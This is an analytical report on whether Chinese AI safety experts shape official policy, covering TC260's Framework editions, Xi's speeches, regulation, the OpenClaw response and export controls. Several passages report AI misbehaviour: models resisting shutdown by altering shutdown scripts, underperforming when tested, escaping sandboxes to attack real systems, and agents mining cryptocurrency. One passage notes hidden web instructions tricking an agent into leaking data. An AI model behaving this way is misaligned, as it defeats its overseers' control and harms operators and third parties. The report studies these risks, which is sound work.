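Chinese state media also sometimes treat safety as a question of who is included. In September 2026, after American AI executives had called for slower frontier development, a China Daily editorial quoted by CNA objected that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". But outward-facing dialogue can also be sincere, because scholars can value diplomacy as a means to safety. In April 2025, Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued that China and the United States should rebuild trust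 in order to deal with existential risks.

Logogram rejects the cruder idea that Chinese scientists talk about danger to fool foreigners. Most of the statements it examines were in Chinese, many in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Logogram concludes that if this were a deception, it would be an extremely incompetent one. But it allows that some experts may speak up mainly to join a supposed global class of far-sighted technologists.

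This is a good answer to the charge that the scientists are insincere, but it does not address the Carnegie researchers' claim about why the government backs them. Officials may promote a professor for diplomatic reasons even if the professor is sincere. Sheehan noticed in 2026 that the people best placed to deal with Americans often lack power within the Chinese system, while those with power often have little experience with foreigners or little wish to talk to them. That is roughly what one would expect if the state valued its safety experts mainly as envoys.

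### Safety still means information control and growth

Graylin came away from the 2026 conference much less hopeful than Triolo. His contacts there equated safety with information control or with compliance. Developers already found the government's rules burdensome, and several people told him that American restrictions on advanced chips made matters worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing.

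He concluded that foreign proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in China, but that joint work against people who would misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks might. He also said that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability. A local official who made a developer delay a model because of catastrophic risk would endanger jobs, growth and innovation, with no obvious gain in social stability.

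Alex Colville of the China Media Project made the sharpest case for the third reading in July 2025. He was arguing against Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had pointed to a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as a sign that they agreed with developers abroad. Colville replied that since at least February 2024 the regulator had been preparing its own standards for testing chatbots, with political content at the top of the list. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to those standards. He argued that when they promised "safety", they already knew what the state would require under that name.

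Colville also asked approved chatbots about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

These facts show that Chinese companies take part in information control. The companies may also have meant something else by their pledge, since a developer can filter political answers and also test whether its model helps people make weapons. Colville does not deny this. He supports dialogue on catastrophic risks and accepts that some items in the standards match foreign concerns. His stronger objection is that political control through AI is one of the dangers safety researchers worry about, so foreigners should not welcome agreement with the party's idea of safety. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens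 Protection of Rights*, extends the point to other countries, where people who adopt Chinese models may also adopt the censorship built into them.

A later version gives more weight to growth. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main debate in China is between control and speed. The security agencies and the CAC want to keep control of information and social order. The planning and industry ministries want people to use AI as quickly as possible, and the government's AI+ initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee acknowledges that a smaller community worries about frontier risks, but thinks it has far less institutional authority than either camp. She also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" over AI.

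Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the essay lists six main risks, among them a threat to the security of the political regime. According to Lee, Chen put political security first and warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership, tighter governance of online information and more domestic technology, but he did not call for slowing AI development. Because Chen is an intelligence chief, his essay is a better guide to the views of the security agencies than to those of the whole government.

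Some Chinese scientists share the worry that development crowds out safety. Huang has called for people to invest as much in dealing with risks as they put into their enthusiasm for development, though he doubted that this was realistic. Logogram notes that even his own institution, BAAI, has not become a major producer of safety research.

### Where the readings fit together

The Carnegie researchers could hold both of the first two readings because they asked what CnAISDA does for different people. They wrote that it gives the party leadership a "passport" to important conversations about AI, and gives the experts a platform that lends their concern legitimacy. The government wants to take part in discussions abroad and needs people whom foreign scientists respect, and those people gain a standing they can use at home. They may also bring ideas back. For example, a Chinese industry alliance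 produced its own version of the safety commitments that developers had made at a summit in Seoul.

Sheehan's observation about power suggests that this could fail, because a professor may become indispensable at foreign summits without leading any ministry in Beijing to change its plans.

Information control is also compatible with other kinds of safety. The CAC can add questions about chemical weapons to a test that begins with political ones, and Lee notes that its latest governance framework recognises both loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. The second and third readings fit together even more easily. Wang says China promotes a model of global AI governance that emphasises sovereignty and state control, which would win support from governments that also want to control information.

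Almost everyone accepts that Chinese leaders want influence abroad, political control and growth, and that some of them have at least heard the experts' warnings. The readings differ mainly on what takes priority when these aims conflict, for instance when a safety test would delay a popular model or upset a plan for faster adoption.

### Three questions that divide them

Those conflicts can be studied through three questions: where official wording comes from, what regulators and companies do, and whom the dialogue addresses.

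| Question | If experts are shaping policy (first reading) | If the dialogue mainly serves diplomacy (second reading) | If safety means information control and growth (third reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does official wording come from? | Specific proposals appear in experts' work first, then in party and government texts meant for officials at home | The strongest wording appears in speeches and declarations for foreigners and follows the language of international summits | Officials fit new terms such as "loss of control" into an older vocabulary of political security and stability |
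| What do regulators and companies do? | Regulators start to require tests for dangerous capabilities, and companies accept some cost or delay | Pledges remain voluntary and little changes at home | Regulators enforce content rules strictly; companies do what approval requires; growth usually wins a conflict |
| Whom does the dialogue address? | Chinese officials and engineers, with foreign contacts as a source of ideas and support | Foreign governments and scientists, and potential users in developing countries | At home, companies that must comply; abroad, governments that want control over information |

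The order in which a phrase appears can mislead, because a Chinese scientist and a party drafter may both have taken it from the same foreign summit. A distinctive proposal such as Zhou Hui's safety valve would be better evidence of influence. It also matters which experts officials listen to. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has said that intelligent machines cannot completely obey human control and need some freedom and initiative. Official texts that require constant human control do not follow his view, though they may owe something to other scientists.

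China's conduct should be the hardest test for the first reading, and the reading's most careful advocates accept that test. The Carnegie researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that the "truest test" of CnAISDA's influence was whether China would act to reduce frontier risks as well as talk about them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's forum that Xi's speech would soon lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. If the regulator blocked a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, both the second and the third readings would look much weaker. But Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI accident could quickly turn officials' attention back to risk, so a rule written in the weeks after one might result more from the accident than from years of expert advice.

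The audience question can be tested over time. The American government lost much of its interest in AI safety in 2025. If Chinese institutions had been speaking mainly to Washington, their interest should have faded soon afterwards. Continued interest would not refute Lu's version of the second reading, because she expects China to court foreign experts and customers well beyond Washington. The dialogue would count against her version only if it continued where few foreigners are listening, such as in Chinese-language journals, training for officials and the committees that write technical standards.

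## Did the experts' concerns enter official texts?

Chinese official texts now warn of AI-assisted weapons, models that deceive their testers and AI systems that escape human control. Chinese scientists raised most of these dangers earlier, but it is hard to establish that their warnings led officials to include them, because officials also read foreign research, follow accidents abroad and prepare for summits.

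Four things together would make a strong case for influence:

1. experts made the point before officials did;
2. the official wording resembles theirs in some distinctive way;
3. those experts, or people who work with them, helped to draft the text;
4. no other cause explains the wording and its timing equally well.

The fact that experts raised a concern before it appeared in an official text is little evidence that they influenced the text. By 2024 Chinese scientists had warned publicly about so many dangers that almost any danger an official mentioned would have seemed to come from them. Outsiders can partly check who helped draft the AI Safety Governance Framework, because the standards committee TC260 thanks contributors at the back, but nobody outside the leadership's circle knows who writes Xi's speeches.

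### The plenum's twelve characters

In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety or security, in a clause of twelve Chinese characters that names no particular danger. Earlier that year Xue Lan and his co-authors had warned in *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but the clause shares only its general subject with their article. The clause also had official precedents, including the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which called for a system to supervise and assess AI safety, with monitoring and early warning. An official could have written the 2024 clause from that plan without consulting a scientist.

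The clause was new mainly in its rank and its placement among public dangers such as unsafe food and natural disasters. Experts may have argued for adding AI to that list, but the published decision does not show who added it.

### Three editions of the Framework

Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) went into far more detail. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that come from its use. The drafters warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they asked developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training sets. They also proposed a register of AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but did not set the level. They included no separate entry for open-weight models and noted only that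 flaws in a foundation model spread to whatever people build on it.

Loss of control came last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views of work, education and having children. The drafters imagined AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from people. The official English version calls this "a risk". A Reuters report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), translates the sentence more cautiously, as a possibility the drafters could not rule out. The countermeasures for ethical risks are emergency controls for important sectors and steps against discrimination. These measures would do little against an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere.

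Speakers at Concordia AI's forum that July worried about AI systems that copy themselves or seek power, and TC260 later raised the same concerns in fairly similar wording. But foreign researchers had discussed these ideas for years, and TC260 also included self-awareness, which is an odd addition. CAICT gave self-awareness its own category in 2025, so TC260's drafters may have combined ideas from more than one group.

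The national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, organised the drafting of the second edition (September 2025) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), according to the announcement translated by Geopolitechs. Contributors included research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open-weight models. The second edition warned that defects in such models would spread as users adapted them, and that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". The only remedy it offered was to assess the spread of defects more thoroughly. It also warned that terrorists might find dangerous knowledge about weapons through AI systems that look up documents while answering.

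Loss of control, once the last item on a list, became part of one of the Framework's governing principles, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Prothom Alo, the Framework now described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence as the start of such a scenario. It also proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations and human control that would leave people the final decision at critical stages.

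Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought this edition of the Framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who had spoken at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, published a commentary on the CAC's website. He wrote that the Framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. The commentary shows that the CAC trusted him, but he may not have helped draft the Framework.

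TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, names the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies as two of the drafting bodies. Neither is a member of CnAISDA.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes part of the danger as something that has already happened. It cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when a user told them to and altered the shutdown script. Other models in these reports deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The framework classes such behaviour, along with poor alignment during training, as a risk inherent in the model. According to the preface, AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and people should watch whether its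 speed and direction outrun human foresight and control. The framework also calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

The third edition treats open and closed models almost evenly. It criticizes open models because users can strip their safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy, and closed models because their safeguards are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Both criticisms are fair, but the balance also suits China, whose companies release many open models and compete with closed American ones.

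The document has a separate heading for cyberattacks. It predicts that attackers will give orders in ordinary language and that defences based on fixed rules will fail. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system.

### Specialists inside the committee

The new chapter on agents is a modest but fairly clear example of expert influence. In spring 2026 TC260 published a long report that, according to AI Safety in China's summary, sorted agent risks by perception, planning, memory and action. In September the Framework used nearly the same divisions: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory.

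Zhu Xufeng, a dean at Tsinghua University, had launched a different scheme at the World AI Conference in July. *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01, explains that Zhu sorted the risks by whether an agent might damage people's knowledge, the setting it works in, social groups or the physical environment. TC260 apparently relied more on its own specialists than on Zhu.

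The preface's remark on recursive self-improvement is more likely to have come from the safety dialogue. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned about it that July. A year later, Concordia AI presented a report on 47 frontier models that named recursive self-evolution among four new challenges, according to HK01. Concordia AI had by then joined TC260's AI safety working group, and the third edition appeared less than two months later. This comes close to meeting the first three conditions, although membership of the working group does not prove that Concordia AI helped write the preface. It does not meet the fourth, because Yoshua Bengio and other foreign speakers discussed the same subject in Shanghai the week of Concordia AI's presentation, and a drafter could have heard it from them.

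State television interviewed people from the drafting bodies, and 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website, reported the interviews. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre discussed gaps in compliance testing, such as in checks for polluted training data and back doors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the Academy of Cyberspace Studies described repeated testing as models change. Nobody in the report mentioned AI that improves itself.

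Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, thought agents were the main reason for the update. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview on a Hangzhou news site, he said that an agent's online actions can now have physical effects. Companies that listened to the people explaining the Framework would therefore start with their data and agents, and might not read the preface.

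### "Loss of control" in expert and official texts

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, can describe a skidding car as well as a superintelligence, so the table lists the danger that each text concerns. It compares the experts' main texts with the official ones. Some texts describe the danger without using the term.

| Date | Author | Text | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Expert committee of the science ministry | Ethical norms | AI that does not remain under human control |
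| 2024, first half | Xue Lan and co-authors | Article in *Science* | Irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI |
| July 2024 | Central Committee | Third Plenum decision | None in particular |
| September 2024 | TC260 | Framework 1.0 | AI that takes control from people; also faults in systems such as self-driving cars |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA | Founding initiative | AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
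| April 2025 | Politburo | Study-session readout | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| September 2025 | TC260 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence; also the spread of weapons knowledge |
| January 2026 | Xi Jinping | Remarks at a study session | Loss of control over future technologies in general |
| May 2026 | CAC and two other agencies | Opinions on agents | Agents that go wrong in operation |
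| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Speech at the World AI Conference | Loss of control over AI, not further defined |
| September 2026 | CAC official; TC260 | Public remarks; Framework 3.0 | Models that escape tests and attack real systems; self-improvement |

Experts used "loss of control" in its strongest sense before officials did, but official texts also apply the phrase to more ordinary failures. One passage in the second edition of the Framework concerns "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which means the information getting out rather than an AI system escaping human control. In May 2026 the CAC and its partners listed "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, where it could mean a malfunction. Because the phrase took on these broader meanings as it became more common in official texts,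 counting its appearances is a poor way to measure the experts' influence.

MIRI quotes Xi asking, in his July speech, for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, in a judgement published by DigiChina, considered the speech his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the phrase. A reader who had only the summary could wrongly conclude that Xi had avoided the subject.

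### Early warning

Early warning at first seems a more likely case of expert influence. CnAISDA's founding initiative of 11 February 2025 called for early warning about AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. On 25 April, the Politburo's readout called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. CnAISDA had government support and Xue advises the State Council, so the association's argument could have reached the leadership in the ten weeks between the two documents.

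The phrase "early warning" in the April readout need not have come from CnAISDA's proposal. It had been in the State Council's plan since 2017, and Chinese officials who deal with floods and storms use it routinely. In his July 2026 speech, Xi used "warning" for both a system to catch dangers from AI and an AI-powered weather service that China would share with 30 countries. The April readout also omits the distinctive part of CnAISDA's proposal, the link between early warning and existential risk.

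Leaders had started to talk about AI safety before CnAISDA appeared. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who heads the party's commission on science and technology, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. According to AI Safety in China, he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence on a motorway. In Concordia AI's view, AI safety was gaining a place in national security planning throughout early 2025. CnAISDA may have been one result of the leadership's growing interest rather than its cause.

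TC260 then worked on the emergency part of the readout. On 22 September 2025 it published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that they did not explicitly address frontier risks. It also reported that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, released earlier that year, were limited to current harms. Even if CnAISDA helped put early warning into the Politburo's readout, the officials who turned the readout into technical documents did not keep its concern with catastrophe.

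### Xi's borrowed vocabulary

The clearest match in wording is the phrase "inherent and secondary" risks of AI (内生和衍生风险), which Xi asked his audience to take seriously in July 2026. Xiaomeng Lu, writing for DigiChina, found the phrase's prominence notable because leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it in a brief list.

Both terms are classes of risk in TC260's Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the second edition added "derivative" risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. That edition came out ten months before Xi spoke. The first edition has only inherent and application risks, and Wen also says the derivative class was added in the second, though Geopolitechs believes it already existed in the first. The connection is hard to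 see in English because the same Chinese word, 衍生, is translated inconsistently. In the third edition's English table of contents, TC260 translates it as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

This is the best evidence in the sequence that a technical document shaped a leader's speech, because TC260's contributors used the pair of terms before Xi did and the pair is too specialised to be ordinary political language. It is not known how the terms reached his speechwriters. The most likely route is through the CAC, which guides the Framework and would naturally supply its own categories when a leader asked about AI risk. Chinese engineers may also have used the pair before TC260 did. Either way, the credit belongs more to the people who write standards under the regulator than to the well-known scientists who warn about extinction.

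In 2021, the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue, wrote norms that used almost the same words as Xi's later insistence that AI remain "always under human control." But Premier Li Qiang and others had called for human control in the years between, so Xi's speechwriters did not need to consult the norms. The party also values control so highly that it needed little persuasion to want it over AI.

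After July, experts borrowed from official language rather than the reverse. The preface to TC260's third edition refers to the four "questions posed by our times" from Xi's speech, such as how to get along with thinking machines. The edition's principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the same order as Xi. Scholars also borrowed from him. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, cites Xi's remark on human control to support an argument about frontier risks. Similar wording after July shows mainly that experts and officials had both read the speech, so earlier texts are much better evidence of whether experts' concerns entered official texts.

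### Does Xi mean alignment?

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as foreign AI safety researchers understand it. She thinks Xi probably meant AI systems running amok, but that neither the speech nor other policy signals make clear whether he shares the researchers' explanation of why they might. An essay published in the party's leading theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a wider idea of human control, including preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, a country could lose control of AI through laziness even if every model worked as intended.

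Arcesati sees one hint of concern about the design of models in the word "inherent". The hint is weak, because TC260 uses the word broadly in the Framework. The inherent risks in the third edition include deceptive models and poor alignment, but also badly labelled data, faulty chips and foreign export controls that cut off supplies.

The Framework is easier to interpret than Xi's statements. It says that inadequate alignment in training can leave a model without a proper grasp of its safety rules, and that a model may hide its abilities from its testers. These are recognisably alignment researchers' concerns. Arcesati's doubt has therefore become much harder to maintain about the committee, though it remains reasonable about Xi.

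### Other causes

According to Lu, officials took the safety of foundation models seriously only once Chinese models neared the frontier. This explains the leaders' new attention in 2026 fairly well, but not why TC260 wrote about AI seizing control in September 2024, several months before DeepSeek's R1 model led many people to think China was catching up. Some technical experts evidently took the danger seriously while decision-makers, by Lu's account, still thought it remote.

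Recent AI incidents explain much of the official language of September 2026. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. The warning closely matches what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Prothom Alo. The regulator also flagged risks from AI in biology, according to the headline of AI Safety in China's 10 September issue, and those incidents do not explain that concern.

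The attack is less likely to have influenced Xi's speech. He gave it on 17 July, the same month as the attack, and his staff had probably prepared the text well in advance. Smaller incidents were already known by then. HK01 mentions agents that had changed system permissions at night or used a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency since the start of the year. These incidents could have made officials more receptive to the experts' warnings, though influence of this kind depends on luck.

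Chinese diplomats also used this vocabulary, but they do not seem to have prompted it. On 15 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered questions about warnings from American AI researchers by calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he repeated the phrase "inherent and secondary" and mentioned the new edition of the Framework, released the day before. Xi was due to visit Washington soon afterwards, but TC260 has released every edition in mid-September or a few days earlier, during the national cybersecurity week. Lu adds that Xi had already given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before his Shanghai speech.

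Chinese officials can also learn about these risks directly from foreign sources. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that party cadres have been brushing up on international theories of AI's "catastrophic risks". In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the translator, Jeffrey Ding, found that a Chinese government think tank's sources included Stanford's AI Index and a paper from a German research centre. Yao and Xue may have helped to make such material respectable, but officials did not depend on them to find it.

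### CAICT's lower ranking

A 58-page report on AI safety by the think tank CAICT is the strongest evidence against a general change of mind. It came out on 24 November 2025, two months after the second edition of the Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The report's four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so it had more official backing than a typical academic paper.

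They proposed to rank risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's summary, risks with serious consequences that already occur in present systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are less severe but likely. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence get medium-to-low priority because, although very severe, they are unlikely soon and depend on immature technology. The authors still advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

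The method largely determines the outcome. A danger that depends on technology nobody has built yet will score low on likelihood and maturity, and a high severity score cannot make up for both. This is a sensible way to allocate next year's budget, but it is less suitable for a disaster that people could not reverse, because by the time its likelihood is high they may have no time left to prepare. The incidents that TC260 listed in 2026, in which models resisted shutdown and broke out of tests, ought to raise the ranking under the same method, so CAICT might give a different answer today.

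The report also suggests that a prominent warning may achieve little. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, spoke in Shanghai in July 2025 about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI was surprised to find no discussion of those weapons in his institution's report four months later. CAICT's safety tests had also narrowed. In April 2024 they covered a model's "appeal for power" and its "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI found only hallucination results in the update for the first quarter of 2025.

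Three days after CAICT's report, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an increasingly prominent risk. Concordia AI thought it was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper did not extend the warning to biological or nuclear weapons. Alongside this warning, it mentions a specialist workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia AI suspects, however, that the drafters wanted to advertise China's part in the workshop.

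### What would settle the question

It would help most if TC260 published successive drafts of the Framework with contributors' comments. Readers could then see who asked for the sentence on recursive self-improvement and whether anyone tried to remove it. The list of contributors shows who was consulted, but it does not distinguish a laboratory that wrote a clause from a company that objected to it.

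The best hope for evidence linking expert advice to Xi's speeches is that a university publicises an internal report on which a leader wrote an instruction. The announcement would be convincing if it gave the content and date of the advice, and the advice came before the speech. A general claim to have informed the leadership about AI risk would add very little.

Without such documents, the best test is whether an official text contains a proposal specific enough to recognise. A mention of early warning is not enough, because everybody uses the term. CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" in its English initiative, and an official text that set them would be a match. So would one that set the computing capacity above which developers must register a model. TC260 proposed such a threshold in 2024 but left the figure blank.

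Timing could help to distinguish the experts' influence from that of accidents and summits. If TC260 keeps to its usual schedule, the fourth edition of the Framework is due in September 2027. If the drafters expanded the passages on deception and self-improvement after a year without major accidents or summits, neither would explain the change well. An official draft of an AI law would be even more useful evidence. The legislature normally publishes its drafts for comment, and this one could be compared with Zhou Hui's published proposal for a power to suspend dangerous AI development.

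## Do regulators and companies act on them?

Chinese regulators enforce their rules on political content much more strictly than anything they have written about catastrophic risk. Cyberattacks are becoming an exception. In October 2026 two ministries drafted export controls that cover AI tools for cyberattacks, and that autumn several developers limited how much their models could help hackers. Concern about AI escaping human control has so far led mainly to tests and voluntary promises.

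### What companies must test before release

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must first run a set of tests and submit the results. This requirement slowed the industry considerably in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, a podcast interview, Matt Sheehan recalled that companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first applications. The approvals were essentially licences then and have since become more like registration. But the tests still take many hours of staff time, and Sheehan said the overwhelming majority of those hours go on political content and social issues.

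*China Chatbot 26*, from Lingua Sinica's newsletter on Chinese media, likewise describes the party's idea of safety as a substantial part of the tests. A company preparing for approval will work hardest on the questions most likely to get its application rejected.

The assessment also does not cover some of the models that worry safety researchers most. Legal scholars and industry experts, including Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that China regulates providers of AI services but exempts research and open-source model releases. According to AI Safety in China, they considered this good for innovation but wanted more caution with frontier models, because misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks". By their account, a developer can publish the weights of a powerful model without the assessment that a public chatbot built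 on it would need.

The rules on frontier AI also do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Zhang said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government promptly. This means that people under pressure to release a model have much of the responsibility for deciding whether it is dangerous.

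Two other legal scholars, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track where they spread. They didn't think such models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that this could change quickly if capabilities jumped. As Concordia AI reported, they proposed a permanent risk assessment centre and three tiers of risk, based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* later suggested the government might adopt a tiered system.

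The AI article that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 doesn't fill these gaps, because it assigns tasks to the state but no new duties to developers. AI Safety in China noted that the article also doesn't directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published a month earlier, are more practical. They sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams and hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, report significant incidents to regulators and, if necessary, suspend a service or retrain a model.

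A chatbot that teaches hacking techniques counts as a content incident under this scheme. The guidelines have no category for a model that resists its operators, though a company could probably file some cases under cyberattacks. The procedures could still help in such an emergency, because a company that has practised suspending a service can do so whatever the reason.

### The response to OpenClaw

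The spread of the agent software OpenClaw in early 2026 tested how quickly the authorities could deal with a new AI hazard that was not mainly about content. In mid-March, CNCERT warned, for example, that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data, and that the agent could misread what its user wanted or install malicious plug-ins.

A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster mascot. It warned that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation. The subject drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI.

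The agencies then moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, from choosing a cloud service to uninstalling the software. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their security. Working through cloud companies makes sense because each can change settings for many users at once.

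All this happened within a few months, which is fast for any government. It also shows that Chinese agencies can act on AI risks other than forbidden speech. But they responded with warnings, guidance, a draft guide and tests, and Concordia AI's account mentions no fine or order to withdraw the software. Cybersecurity staff also already knew how to handle the dangers, such as data theft and malicious plug-ins.

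Sheehan argued that China's content rules had given it the tools to handle AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could, if the party came to see them as being as serious a threat as the content those rules target. Officials could add questions to their existing testing system rather than build a new one, and by the summer of 2026 they had good reason to consider doing so.

### Export controls on AI models

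RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the United States used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models. In July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials met domestic developers to discuss restricting or licensing exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The officials also considered making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law and restricting funding for AI start-ups.

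On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The public could comment until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A registration requirement was binding immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way.

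ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the list with such an interim system, and concluded that the government was collecting data before deciding what to license. A company would have to register if it sold or licensed a listed technology abroad, or if a foreign entity took control of it. The last case resembles that of Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

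The draft would require licences to export the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk explains that the controls would cover any model that met at least one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training, a measure of computing work | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
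| At least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| A place in the world's top 10 for performance, number of calls, safety, training efficiency or other measures | Depends on which ranking officials use |

The Straits Times describes the parameter threshold more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public order. The final rules will need to settle this difference, which could matter to a company whose large model is trained only on public text.

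The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, including released model weights, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences. People abroad could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

#### Safety or leakage?

The Commerce Ministry says it wants to stop non-state actors and other malicious users from attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The clearest evidence of this aim is a proposed ban on exporting AI tools capable of such attacks. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) describes this proposal alongside possible restrictions on leading language models. A government that feared misuse would try to limit the spread of tools that can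 break into a power company's network, because they are dangerous whoever developed them.

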